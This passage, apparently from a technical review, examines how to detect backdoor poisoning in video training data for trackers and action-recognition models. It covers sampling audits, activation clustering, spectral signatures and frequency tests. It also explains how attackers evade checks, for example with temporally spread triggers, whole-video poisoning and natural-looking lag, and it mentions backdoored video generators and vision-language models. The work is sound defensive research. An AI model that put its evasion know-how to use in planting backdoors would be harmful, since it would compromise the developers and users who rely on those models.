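Someone inspecting a video dataset will probably start by checking single frames, because this takes little computation and tools made for photographs work on frames without changes. Such a check relies on up to four assumptions. The first is that each poisoned frame contains enough of the trigger to notice, which is false when the trigger is spread over time. The second is that poisoned frames are a minority of the frames the defender compares them with, and the third is that frames are independent samples. Poisoning whole videos can violate both. The fourth, which some checks make, is that the annotation is wrong, so those checks miss clean-label poison however it is arranged across frames. Few checks need all four assumptions, so the attacker's gain from breaking one depends on the check.

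### Frames with too little signal

Li, Wang and colleagues spread their trigger over time to evade defences that examine frames individually. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a trigger made from a lag of a few frames, like the stutter of a poor connection. Each frame can be genuine, with only its timing wrong, so even a perfect frame-level check could miss the trigger. On UCF-101, the lag made I3D, another action-recognition model, choose the attacker's label for 97.2 per cent of triggered clips, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell by only one point.

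STRIP and activation clustering both failed when Li, Wang and colleagues applied them against the temporally spread trigger. STRIP uses the model's output and activation clustering uses its internal activations, and SlowFast computes both from the whole clip. Neither defence examined frames one at a time, so their failure doesn't prove that spreading a signal over time defeats frame-level checks.

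A trigger may also escape detection simply because it looks like an ordinary fault in a video. In tests by Hammoud and colleagues, activation clustering found about 34 per cent of the poisoned clips when each frame contained an image-style trigger. It found none when the trigger was a lag or motion blur, even though motion blur is visible in a single frame.

A visible patch is no harder to see when every frame is poisoned, and a frame-level check that can recognise it gets more chances to do so. Attackers also have a reason to keep triggers conspicuous. Of the three patterns Huang and colleagues tried, the most colourful did the most damage and a plain white square did the least. They also note that complex patterns are more likely to arouse suspicion. Li, Wang and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often as they made the change fainter.

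But a trigger's visibility depends on the measure. When Li, Wang and colleagues judged similarity by the worst window, the white BadNets square was far more conspicuous than the temporally spread trigger. Averaged over all windows, the square scored 0.987 and the temporally spread trigger 0.983, which makes the square the smaller change. The square covers only about 0.9 per cent of the picture. A defender doesn't have the originals to compare with, but any score that averages over the full frame can dilute the effect of a small patch in the same way.

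The dilution can be worse for trackers, because Huang and colleagues scale their pattern to the object. For an object 100 pixels wide and 60 high, the default pattern is about 12 pixels wide. It covers 0.015 per cent of a 1280-by-720 frame but 0.13 per cent of the search region, about nine times as much. A defender should therefore check the crops that the tracker will train on. Patterns outside the search region can be ignored, because the training program cuts them away.

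### When most of the comparison frames are poisoned

Many data checks look for outliers, so they need a comparison group in which most samples are clean. Tracking data has no classes to use as groups, so the most convenient group is the video itself, whose frames share a scene, a camera and an object. If an attacker poisons 10 per cent of frames at random, the poisoned frames are outliers in their own videos. But if the attacker poisons whole videos, every frame in the group contains the trigger, and the clean frames that would reveal it are in other videos.

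The defender can respond by comparing each frame with the whole dataset, where poisoned frames are still a minority, at 10 per cent. But this makes the trigger harder to detect, because videos also differ in things like lighting, compression and broadcasters' logos. Grouping videos by contributor would reduce this variation, but it could recreate the problem on a larger scale, since one malicious contributor may have poisoned everything in the group.

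An attacker can also alter very few frames per video. Hammoud and colleagues write that poisoning fewer frames "clearly" makes the attack less detectable, but they didn't test this. They did show that altering one frame in a 32-frame clip is enough to implant a working backdoor. Whether this is also harder to detect depends on the check. A defender who samples frames at random is less likely to draw the altered frame, but a defender who compares neighbouring frames can detect it most easily when it sits between two clean ones.

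### Three hundred frames or three videos

Neighbouring frames in a video are usually almost identical. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) maps the average similarity of features between frames in UCF-101, and its adversarial attack works by making neighbouring frames less alike. This similarity means an auditor learns much less about a dataset from 100 frames of one video than from 100 frames taken from different videos.

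The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1 per cent of a large collection of 100-frame videos, and an auditor has time to view 300 frames. The table gives the chance that those 300 include any poisoned frames.

| How the auditor picks 300 frames | Random-frame poisoning | Whole-video poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| One frame from each of 300 videos | 95% | 95% |
| Three frames from each of 100 videos | 95% | 63% |
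| All 100 frames of 3 videos | 95% | 3% |

With random-frame poisoning, each frame has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, whichever video it comes from, so the chance that a sample of 300 frames includes poison is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. With whole-video poisoning, the chance depends only on the number of videos sampled, and for three videos it is 1 − 0.99³, or 3 per cent. The auditor sees three poisoned frames on average in all six cases. In the worst case, however, about 97 audits in 100 contain no poisoned frames, and the other 3 usually contain a hundred each.

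If a fraction *p* of the videos is poisoned, an auditor who samples *n* of them at random has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of picking at least one poisoned video. A 95 per cent chance requires about 3/*p* videos. The auditor therefore needs 29 videos at the usual poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and about 3,000 at 0.1 per cent.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises poison on sight. If the auditor recognised only half of the poisoned frames, checking one frame from each of 300 videos would reveal the poison 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. Recognition is less of a problem in the three-video audit, because the auditor has a hundred chances to notice the trigger in a poisoned video, but the difficulty is drawing such a video.

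An audit that samples frames from too few videos can miss whole-video poisoning. Spreading the sample over more videos takes almost no extra effort and makes whole-video poisoning as easy to find as random-frame poisoning. However, an auditor can't see flicker or lag in isolated frames. Viewing three consecutive frames from each of the 300 videos would solve this, but it would take three times the effort.

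### Adding up faint evidence

If each frame contains too little of the trigger, a defender might add up the evidence from many frames. In a second illustration, a detector gives each frame a suspicion score, and a weak trigger raises that score by 0.3 standard deviations. If the defender accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of clean material, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A single triggered frame then exceeds it only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a clean frame.

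Adding the scores of *n* independent frames multiplies the trigger's effect by *n* but the random variation only by √*n*. For 32 frames, the sum shifts by 0.3 × √32 = 1.7 standard deviations, and the defender flags it about 26 per cent of the time. A trigger that raised the score of a single frame by 1.7 standard deviations would have the same chance of detection. Spreading a trigger over many frames therefore doesn't hide it from a defender who adds their scores, at least when the frames are independent.

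Real frames are not independent. If one frame scores high because of an odd texture in the background, the next frame probably scores high for the same reason, and adding the two repeats the error instead of averaging it out. If every two frames have correlation *ρ*, the shift of the sum is

0.3 × √[*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)]

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1, 32 frames are worth about 8 independent ones, and even an endless video is worth no more than 10. In practice the correlation is lower between frames far apart, so widely spaced frames add more evidence than consecutive ones.

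The calculation also assumes that the defender knows what to add up. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could test, say, 100 candidate patterns, but would then need a much higher threshold for each test to keep the total rate of false alarms near 1 per cent. The defender may also not know whether the trigger raises or lowers the score. The trigger used by Li, Wang and colleagues consists of waves, which can raise a score in one frame and lower it in another, so the changes could cancel out in a plain sum. The defender could add squared scores instead, but then the noise would add up along with the signal.

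| Test, with about 1% false alarms in total | Chance of detecting the trigger |
|---|---|
| One frame | 2% |
| 32 independent frames, each judged on its own | 3% |
| Sum over 32 independent frames | 26% |
| Sum over 32 frames, correlation 0.1 | 7% |
| Sum over 32 frames, correlation 0.5 | 3% |
| Sum over 32 independent frames, 100 candidate patterns | 2% |
| Sum of squared scores, 32 independent frames, direction unknown | 3% |

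Either a moderate correlation or an unknown pattern removes most of the advantage of pooling. Longer videos help somewhat. If the frames were independent and the pattern known, about 60 frames would give a 50 per cent chance of detection and 175 would give a 95 per cent chance. LaSOT's videos have far more frames than that, but nobody knows how many independent frames they are equivalent to for a given detector.

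### Correct boxes

A check for misplaced boxes misses clean-label poison in any layout, but the layout affects whether an attacker needs to falsify boxes at all. Clean-label poison also worked better in whole videos than in random frames when Gu and colleagues attacked the size and path of the box together. One of these attacks aimed to shrink the box of SiamFC++ on GOT-10k and hold it still. The overlap, evidently with the box the attacker wanted, was 0.535 for whole videos with falsified boxes, 0.558 for whole videos with correct boxes, 0.432 for random frames with correct boxes, and 0.294 for the benign tracker.

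An early attack on video classifiers also succeeded with correctly labelled videos. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) manipulated several models by poisoning a small proportion of the training videos. Li, Zhong and colleagues point out that this attack needed the trigger in every frame. Zhao and colleagues claim only that it resists detection "to some extent", so the detectors they tried evidently had some success.

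Checks that ignore the annotations can still detect poisoned frames whose boxes are correct. Huang and colleagues took ten frames from each of ten LaSOT videos and plotted the features that a backdoored SiamRPN++ computed for clean and poisoned frames. The two sets of features formed clearly separate groups in both the clean-label and dirty-label attacks. A defender could therefore train a tracker on the suspect data and look for a separate group of frames in the features it computes.

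The plot by Huang and colleagues is probably the best evidence that judging frames one at a time can still work on trackers, but it is not a working detector. They knew which frames were poisoned and could colour them accordingly, whereas a defender would have to find the groups without labels, at a poisoning rate that might be well below 10 per cent. Their attack also places the trigger pattern on the background in training and on the object in tests, so features that separate triggered test frames may not separate poisoned training frames as well.

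### What a check on whole videos must do

The calculations suggest that a video-level check should sample across many videos, pool evidence over time, compare neighbouring frames, and compare videos with one another. Each of these steps fails against at least one layout when used alone.

Sampling frames across videos finds visible poison whether the attacker scattered it or filled whole videos with it. It doesn't help against a trigger spread over time, because each sampled frame contains only a faint trace of the trigger, and spreading the sample over more videos doesn't make that trace stronger.

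Pooling scores over time is meant to detect faint triggers, but it can miss random-frame poisoning because the other frames dilute the trigger's effect. Suppose one frame in a 100-frame video contains a strong trigger that raises its score by 3 standard deviations. Adding up all 100 scores reduces the shift to 0.3 standard deviations, which would be detected only about 2 per cent of the time. Judging each frame separately, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of clean videos cause a false alarm, would detect the trigger about 24 per cent of the time. The defender therefore needs to check the highest score in each video as well as the sum.

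*PAT* (2021) describes a detector that combines frames to detect adversarial perturbations. It marks suspicious frames and uses them to decide whether the video is adversarial. It trains on artificial perturbations, so it needs no access to the attack. On a mix of clean videos and videos with sparse and dense attacks, it took an average of 0.01 seconds per video, so running time need not be an obstacle to such a check. Its accuracy may not carry over to backdoor triggers, which are often ordinary-looking patterns.

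Comparing neighbouring frames helps the defender detect poison because the frames are usually similar. If an attacker poisons 10 per cent of frames at random, 99 per cent of the poisoned frames have at least one clean neighbour, leaving aside the ends of the video. Suppose a trigger raises one frame's score by 1 standard deviation and neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a defender checking that frame on its own would flag it about 9 per cent of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, comparing its score with a clean neighbour's would flag it about 46 per cent of the time, because most of the scene cancels out and the difference varies much less than a single score. In real videos, cuts, camera flashes and fast movement also cause sudden differences and would add false alarms.

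If an attacker puts an unchanging trigger in every frame of a video, comparing neighbouring frames finds nothing, because the trigger cancels out along with the scene. Hammoud and colleagues tested triggers that change from frame to frame, such as a patch that moves in every frame, and found them about as effective as fixed ones. Changing triggers would defeat a search for one fixed pattern, but they should produce flicker that a comparison of neighbouring frames can detect.

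*Detecting AI-Generated Video via Frame Consistency* (2024) describes a more elaborate way to compare frames. It converts each frame into features that reflect how similar the frames are, and deliberately suppresses flaws within single frames. A small Transformer then classifies the sequence as real or generated. A defender could use this design to look for lag or flicker, but it would probably miss a constant patch, because the patch is a flaw within single frames. The detector also learns from examples of generated videos, and a defender rarely has examples of the poison to train it on.

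A defender has to compare videos to find a constant patch. Clean-label BadTrack should be vulnerable to this comparison, because Huang and colleagues put the same pattern in one of a few fixed positions relative to the object's box. A defender could align the crops on their boxes and look for a detail that recurs in the same places in unrelated videos. This search would fail against triggers that differ from sample to sample, such as those of Zhang and Lang. Random-frame poisoning would weaken any comparison of whole-video averages, because every video would contain roughly the same share of poisoned frames and none would stand out.

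Comparing clips might reveal a trigger spread across frames. Li, Wang and colleagues add the same amount to the same Fourier coefficients in every poisoned clip, so a defender who averaged each coefficient over many clips might find some averages unusually large. They didn't test this, and natural variation between clips might still hide the difference.

Checks over time also can't be used on all the training data. Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++ on four collections, two of which, COCO and ImageNet DET, consist of still pictures. OSTrack's training data also includes COCO. A still picture has no neighbouring frames to compare or pool, so these collections can only be checked one picture at a time or by comparing pictures with each other.

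### Direct tests

A literature search found no study that ran frame-level and video-level detectors on the same poisoned tracker data. The defences that Huang and colleagues tested neither inspect the training data nor compare frames. Gu and colleagues' tables show how strongly each layout steers the tracker but contain no detection rates. It is therefore plausible but unproven that whole-video poisoning is harder to detect in tracker data.

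The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from research on generated videos. *BadVideo* (2025) describes a backdoored text-to-video model that can spread harmful content across frames, so a moderator who checks each frame separately may miss it. According to the paper, OpenAI's video generator Sora checked one frame per second. Multimodal language models did poorly at finding the backdoored videos, whether or not they were told to consider changes over time. In one test with 50 clean and 50 backdoored videos, the detector flagged 18 per cent of the backdoored videos and 22 per cent of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. Giving GPT-4o more frames greatly increased the cost, but detection remained poor.

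This is some evidence that supplying more frames isn't enough to turn a frame-level check into a video-level one. But it has limited relevance to purpose-built detectors, because the language models received instructions but no training for the task, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the videos were a generator's output, not poisoned training data. A direct test on trackers would be fairly simple, because the attacks of Gu and colleagues already provide the same trigger in both layouts.

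## Inspecting the training videos

Anyone who has the training videos can trace where they came from, look at them, and run statistical tests on them. These checks vary widely in the work they take. Comparing file hashes takes little longer than reading the files, whereas two of the best-known statistical tests need a model already trained on the suspect data.

### Tracing the files

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and for a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to build an altered file that keeps the original's hash. If a dataset's publisher lists the hashes, a laboratory can hash every file it downloads and compare the results with the list. This check detects one altered frame as reliably as a thousand altered videos, whereas someone viewing only a sample could miss it.

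A laboratory can download the videos from an unofficial mirror as safely as from the official site if it checks them against the official site's list of hashes. A list from the mirror gives no protection, because whoever edited the videos could have recomputed the hashes. A match shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher hashed it, so hashes will not reveal videos that a contributor poisoned before the publisher collected them.

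Some collections contain no videos. YouTube-BoundingBoxes, one of the four on which Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++, consists of boxes, timestamps and the identifiers of YouTube videos, so each laboratory downloads the videos itself. A downloaded video may differ from the one the annotators saw, because the owner may have since trimmed or blurred it, or the host may have re-encoded it. Cutting two seconds from the start would put every later box on the wrong frame, even if nobody had changed the annotation file.

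Ordinary hashes are little help here, because re-encoding a video changes its hash even if nobody has tampered with it. A perceptual hash tolerates re-encoding because it shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and records only which cells are brighter than their neighbours, but it also tolerates small triggers. One common version uses a 9-by-8 grid, so in a 1280-by-720 frame each cell is the average of about 12,800 pixels. For an object 100 pixels wide and 60 high, BadTrack's default pattern would cover about 1 per cent of one cell. A perceptual hash can therefore confirm that a laboratory has the right video at the right moment, but it cannot rule out editing. The better remedy is for the publisher to archive the frames that the annotators saw and, where copyright allows, distribute them. Otherwise, a laboratory can at least keep and hash its own download, so that a later audit examines the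 same files as the training run.

### What a reviewer looks at

People who check tracking data mostly look at whether the box fits the object. Huang and colleagues therefore expect clean-label BadTrack to pass manual review, because its boxes are correct and its pattern is in the background. The clean-label attack of Gu and colleagues, which steers the box, puts the pattern on the object, inside the box that reviewers check, so they might catch it even if they miss BadTrack.

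A different display would help with both. SiamRPN++'s training program resizes each search region to 255 pixels square, which makes the pattern in the example above about 9 pixels wide. A reviewer could look at enlarged copies of these crops, without boxes, on a sheet that mixes crops from many unrelated videos. A chessboard patch in one video might belong to the scene, but the same patch would look suspicious if it appeared in separate videos of a kite, a bus and a sheep.

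The trigger pattern may look ordinary to reviewers. On LaSOT, the colourful pattern lowered the AUC of a backdoored SiamRPN++ to 9.1 per cent, the chessboard to 19.5 per cent and a plain white square to 28.1 per cent. A tracker trained on clean data scored between 43 and 46 per cent with the same patterns. An attacker who chooses the white square does less damage, but the square could pass for a sign or a window.

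Hammoud and colleagues used triggers that a reviewer would notice and excuse, such as lag, motion blur and compression glitches. They describe the altered clips as looking completely natural to human inspection, but they didn't test this with reviewers. Their attack is also dirty-label, meaning that the altered clips all carry the label of one action, whatever they show. A reviewer who missed the lag could still see that a clip labelled "apply eye makeup" shows somebody diving. In their scenario, the attacker trains the model on the customer's behalf, and the customer never sees the altered clips. The same poison would be much easier to find in a published dataset.

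### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). A backdoored classifier gives genuine and poisoned samples the same label, but it recognises the genuine ones by the features of their class and the poisoned ones by the trigger together with features of their original class. This difference should be visible in the network's activations.

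The auditor trains a model on the untrusted data, runs the training samples through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer as a vector *z*ᵢ for each sample. For each label, the auditor reduces these vectors to a few dimensions and applies k-means, which divides them into two groups *C*₁ and *C*₂ so as to minimise

Σₖ Σ ‖*z*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ‖², with the inner sum over the samples in *C*ₖ,

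where *μ*ₖ is the mean of group *k*. K-means returns two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the auditor needs a further rule. One rule treats an unusually small group as poison. Another uses the silhouette score. If *a*ᵢ is a sample's average distance to its own group and *b*ᵢ its average distance to the other group, the score is

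*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ),

and an average close to 1 means that the groups are well separated.

The silhouette rule did badly in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). Many sets containing only clean images scored higher than sets that included backdoor samples, so a high score can be a false alarm. These backdoors arose in ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't measure how often clustering misses deliberate poisoning.

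The main evidence for video comes from Hammoud and colleagues, who poisoned 10 per cent of UCF-101 and trained I3D on it. Their version of the method compares the suspect clips with clean ones from the test set. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of poison left after an auditor deletes every flagged clip from a collection that was 10 per cent poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned clips found | Clean clips wrongly flagged | Poisoned share after deletion |
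|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in every frame | 33.8% | 14.3% | 7.9% |
| Wave pattern in every frame | 34.2% | 15.2% | 7.9% |
| Altered frequencies in every frame | 34.1% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| Motion blur | 0.0% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Frame lag | 0.0% | 13.1% | 11.3% |

Even for the patch, only about one in five flagged clips would be poisoned. For lag and blur, the audit deletes only clean clips, which slightly raises the proportion of poisoned clips in the collection.

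These results may understate how well the method works. UCF-101 has 101 classes with roughly 100 training clips each. An attacker who relabels a tenth of the whole collection as one class adds about 1,000 poisoned clips to 100 genuine ones, so treating the smaller group as poison would flag the genuine clips. Hammoud and colleagues may have avoided this error by comparing against clean clips. But it could explain why activation clustering found none of the poison, not even a white patch, when Li, Wang and colleagues altered a fifth of the clips in their tests of a temporally spread trigger. The problem is less likely when auditing a tracker, because poison at the usual rate is a minority of both object crops and background.

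Hammoud and colleagues also tried two defences that don't inspect training data. STRIP, the run-time blending test, could distinguish clips with the patch or the altered frequencies from clean ones, but not clips with the natural effects. Pruning the least active neurons reduced accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds to chance, but the backdoor still worked. All three defences were early methods designed for still images, so the experiment can't show how well a method built for video would work.

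### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures in 2018. The auditor again trains a model on the suspect data and takes a feature vector *z*ᵢ for each sample with a given label. After subtracting the mean *μ*, the auditor stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its top singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the centred features vary most. Each sample gets the score

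*τ*ᵢ = ((*z*ᵢ − *μ*) · *v*)².

The auditor deletes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao and colleagues tested an audit that deletes suspicious training videos, using an I3D model and the UCF-101 dataset. They poisoned 30 of the 101 training videos in one class with a small optimised patch and faint noise that made the original content harder to learn. The audit deleted 30 videos, 28 of them poisoned. It caught 29 poisoned videos when the attack used only the patch, but 12 when it used only the noise, not far above the 9 expected from deleting 30 videos at random.

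The audit therefore worked, missing only two of the 30 poisoned videos, although Zhao and colleagues present their attack as resistant to detection. They object that the attack still succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time with under 1 per cent of the data poisoned. But the original 30 videos were already only 0.3 per cent of the training set, so this does not show that the two missed videos, about 0.02 per cent, would be enough. They give no success rate for a model retrained on the cleaned data. They did find that the attack weakened sharply when they poisoned less than 20 per cent of the target class, and the two missed videos are under 3 per cent of the 71 left in that class. Their case for resistance relies more on tests of other defences. Neural Cleanse, which reverse-engineers triggers, did not flag the model, and random cropping and similar changes during training reduced the attack's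 success rate from 82.2 to 56.3 per cent.

The test favoured the auditor by deleting exactly as many videos as were poisoned, a number that a real auditor would have to guess. An auditor who expected 10 poisoned videos and deleted 10 would leave at least 20 poisoned videos among the remaining 91, or 22 per cent of the class. In that range, the attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

Having a class to look in also helped. Suppose a share *ε* of the samples is poisoned, the trigger shifts their features by a distance Δ in one direction, and clean features have variance *σ*² in that direction. The total variance there is

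*σ*² + *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ²,

and the top singular vector points towards the trigger only if this is larger than the variance in every other direction. Take a strong trigger with Δ = 5*σ*, and let the largest natural variation, perhaps between day and night, have variance 4*σ*². In a class where 30 of 101 videos are poisoned, the variance in the trigger's direction is 6.2*σ*², and the audit finds it. Spread the same 30 videos over a collection of 10,000 without classes and it is less than 1.1*σ*², so the audit finds day and night instead. At the 10 per cent rate usual in tracker experiments it is 3.25*σ*², which is still too little in this example.

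According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, spectral and activation-based filters work against many dirty-label, patch-style poisons. The two video experiments don't fit that pattern well. Activation clustering found a third of the poisoned samples in a dirty-label patch attack, while spectral signatures found nearly all of them in a clean-label attack. The experiments used different methods, triggers and poisoning rates, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

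### Frequency tests

A frequency test needs no trained model, so an auditor can run it before spending anything on training. It relies on the fact that natural pictures have most of their energy in slow changes of brightness, while sharp-edged patches and repeated patterns add energy at higher frequencies. For a square crop *I* that is *N* pixels wide, the discrete cosine transform gives the strength of each frequency:

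*F*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *I*(*x*, *y*) cos[π(2*x* + 1)*u* / 2*N*] cos[π(2*y* + 1)*v* / 2*N*], summed over all pixels.

The auditor groups the frequencies into bands and averages log *F*² within each band to get *E*ₖ. If trusted crops have mean *m*ₖ and standard deviation *s*ₖ in that band, a suspect crop scores

*S* = Σₖ ((*E*ₖ − *m*ₖ) / *s*ₖ)².

A high score means only that the spectrum is unusual. Compression, resizing, sharpening and captions all alter the spectrum, and a tracker's training data usually mixes collections that were processed differently. The trusted crops should therefore come from the same collection as the crops being scored, or at least have the same compression.

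Detecting a small patch also requires a small crop. If the auditor cuts the search region in the earlier example into 64 tiles, BadTrack's default pattern covers about 9 per cent of a tile that contains it, and affects that tile's spectrum far more than it affects the whole region's.

The natural effects that defeated activation clustering would probably be difficult for a frequency test too. Motion blur removes fine detail just as real movement does, and lag needn't alter the spectrum of any single frame. An auditor could extend the transform over time or look for repeated frames, but ordinary processing also repeats frames. For example, converting a film from 24 to 30 frames a second can duplicate one frame in every four. Neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried a frequency test on their attacks, so its performance on tracker data is an open question.

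### What to use instead of a class

Both clustering and spectral signatures compare samples that share a label. A tracker's only labels are "object" and "background", so the auditor has to find narrower groups of samples to compare.

Object crops can be grouped by category if the collection records one. GOT-10k has more than 10,000 videos in 563 categories, or about 18 per category. If an attacker has poisoned 10 per cent of whole videos, a typical category contains about two poisoned ones. These groups are small for clustering, and trackers are not trained to recognise categories, so their features may not separate the categories well. Features from an ordinary image classifier would separate them better, but there is no particular reason to expect a classifier that was never trained on the poisoned videos to respond to the trigger.

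For background crops, position relative to the box is a more promising substitute. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues place the pattern at one of four points around the object. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, about 2.5 per cent of the tiles from each of those positions contain the pattern, compared with about 0.16 per cent when all 64 tiles of every search region are pooled. An attacker who varied the position would remove this advantage.

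Training pairs are most useful for finding falsified boxes. The auditor uses a tracker trained elsewhere to compute features for the boxed contents of two frames from one video, then measures their cosine similarity. A low value suggests that one box is not on the object. If an attacker moves the boxes onto a pattern in random frames, most affected pairs contain one correct and one false box, so their similarity should be low. When the attacker does this to whole videos, both boxes contain the pattern and their similarity may be very high.

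One-stream trackers such as OSTrack give the auditor fewer options. They compute features for the template and the search region together, so a search region has no features until it is paired with a template. The auditor can use the same template for every frame in a video, or score each template and search region as a pair. Scoring all pairs would be wasteful, because a 100-frame video has 4,950 pairs drawn from the same 100 frames.

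The choice of group and unit also depends on how the attacker has distributed the poison. Subtracting a video's average features from each frame helps to isolate a trigger in random frames, but cancels one that appears in every frame.

| Suspected poison | What to compare | What replaces the class | Unit to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the background, random frames | Background tiles | Position relative to the box | Frame, after subtracting the video's average |
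| Pattern in the background, whole videos | Background tiles | Position relative to the box | Video average |
| Pattern on the object, correct boxes, whole videos | Object crops | Object category | Video average |
| Falsified boxes, random frames | Contents of two boxes | Coming from the same video | Pair |
| Lag or flicker | Consecutive frames | Collection and frame rate | Clip |

These pairings follow from how the attacks and audits work, but they have not been tested on trackers. An auditor who doesn't know which attack was used would have to run several audits and accept the false alarms from each.

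### Audits from 2025 and 2026

A short literature search found no audits from 2025 or 2026 of poisoned video training data for trackers or video-language models, but it was not thorough enough to rule them out. The closest work covers still images with text, or generated video.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) looks for poisoned samples in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Like a tracker and unlike a classifier, CLIP learns from pairs and has no fixed list of classes. The paper describes an older method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, that flags the samples with the lowest loss during training. That signal would be hard to use against clean-label BadTrack, because most background is easy to reject and a low loss on it is normal.

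Spectral signatures have done worse on models that write text about pictures. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests them and a filter called Beatrix against an attack named VLOOD, and reports that the attack remains highly resistant to both. It attributes this to the model's representations lying in the space of text, where a method built for image features doesn't work. It also reports no known detection method designed for such models. Defences for video-language models that describe clips would presumably face the same difficulty, and would also have to account for time.

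*BadAction* (2026) attacks interactive video generators and tests two detectors on 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples. T2IShield found 50 per cent of the backdoored samples and UFID found 18 per cent. The stated false-alarm rate is 5 per cent for both, but T2IShield's 98 per cent precision implies only about one false alarm. It might therefore have found more backdoored samples with a looser threshold. Precision would be much lower in a real collection, where poisoned samples are rarer. If 10 per cent of samples were poisoned, only about 29 per cent of those flagged at UFID's rates would be poisoned. Both detectors were designed for diffusion models, and the experiment doesn't test whether either can clean a training set.

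*SCR* (2026) proposes detecting poisoned samples by their residuals from clean references, which a tracker developer could supply by filming a few hundred videos in-house. Like trackers, the models in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) take their target from the user's prompt rather than a class label, so an audit that solved the problem of missing class labels for one might also work for the other.

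### Do poisoned frames stand apart in a tracker's features?

In the feature plot by Huang and colleagues, poisoned frames lie apart from clean ones. Li and colleagues found the same separation for FSBA in all three trackers they attacked, which looks encouraging for auditors who use clustering.

Under FSBA, however, the attacker trains the model to produce this separation and gives the victim only the finished model, so the victim may never have a triggered frame. Clustering the victim's videos would find no poisoned group because they are all clean.

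Li and colleagues' baseline attack flips labels without deliberately pushing the features apart, so it is a better guide to what data poisoning does by itself. The precision figures are for OTB100, with the trigger in the first frame only.

| Attack and tracker | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger shown | Triggered frames in the feature plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, SiamFC | 72.7 | 11.4 | Apart from clean frames |
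| Label flipping, SiamRPN++ | 76.9 | 35.7 | Very close to clean frames |
| Label flipping, SiamFC++ | 79.7 | 77.5 | Very close to clean frames |
| FSBA, SiamFC | 76.0 | 11.1 | Apart from clean frames |
| FSBA, SiamRPN++ | 78.9 | 19.8 | Apart from clean frames |
| FSBA, SiamFC++ | 84.0 | 25.5 | Apart from clean frames |

Li and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks show greater separation between the features of triggered and clean frames. The second row fits this poorly, because label flipping more than halved the precision of SiamRPN++, yet the triggered frames lay very close to the clean ones in the plot. A backdoor can evidently do serious damage without a visible gap between the two sets of features.

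Their other measurements suggest that lowering the poisoning rate shrinks the gap between clean and triggered features faster than it reduces the damage. They attacked SiamFC with FSBA at several poisoning rates and measured this gap. At 10 per cent, it was about 22 times that in a clean tracker. At 4 per cent, it was only 2.7 times that in a clean tracker, but the trigger still reduced precision to 31.3 per cent. Most plots of this kind come from experiments at 10 per cent, so they probably make poisoning look easier to detect than it is at lower rates.

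BadTrack is the more relevant case because its poison is in the dataset. An auditor still has to train a tracker on that dataset to get features to examine, then train again after removing the suspect data. Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++ for 20 epochs and OSTrack for 300, each on four A100 processors. Stopping early would save money but might leave the gap between features too small to detect. In the FSBA experiments on SiamFC, the trigger had already cut precision to 27.7 per cent after five of the 50 epochs, when the distance between features was about a ninth of its final value.

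Huang and colleagues do not state whether the frames in the BadTrack plot had the pattern on the object, as in their tests, or in the background, as in the poisoned training data. They say the separation explains why the tracker behaves differently when the trigger is present, which suggests that the pattern was on the object.

The pattern's position could matter a lot. A pattern on the object changes the features by which the tracker recognises its target, and pushes them towards background. A pattern in the background of a training frame does not change the object's features, and it lies in an area that the tracker has correctly learned to reject. The frame may then look like any other with a busy background.

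However, the tracker must have learned to respond strongly to the pattern, because the pattern can later override the object. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so some of that response should also appear when the pattern is in the background. Huang and colleagues' attention maps support this, since they show the trigger drawing the attention of an OSTrack model backdoored with clean-label poison. Clustering features from small parts of the search region would therefore work better for an auditor than clustering an average over all of it. Anyone who has reproduced BadTrack could settle the question in an afternoon by plotting the actual poisoned training frames this way.

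The choice of tracker also matters. The dirty-label poison works only on SiamRPN++, and when Huang and colleagues trained OSTrack on it, OSTrack's attention stayed on the object. An auditor who trained only OSTrack on that data might see no separate group and release a dataset that still implants a backdoor in someone else's Siamese tracker.

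## Recovering the trigger from a trained model

A defender who has never seen the training data can still reverse-engineer the trigger, using only the trained tracker and some clean videos. Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, and most of its steps have to change before it works on a tracker.

### How Neural Cleanse works

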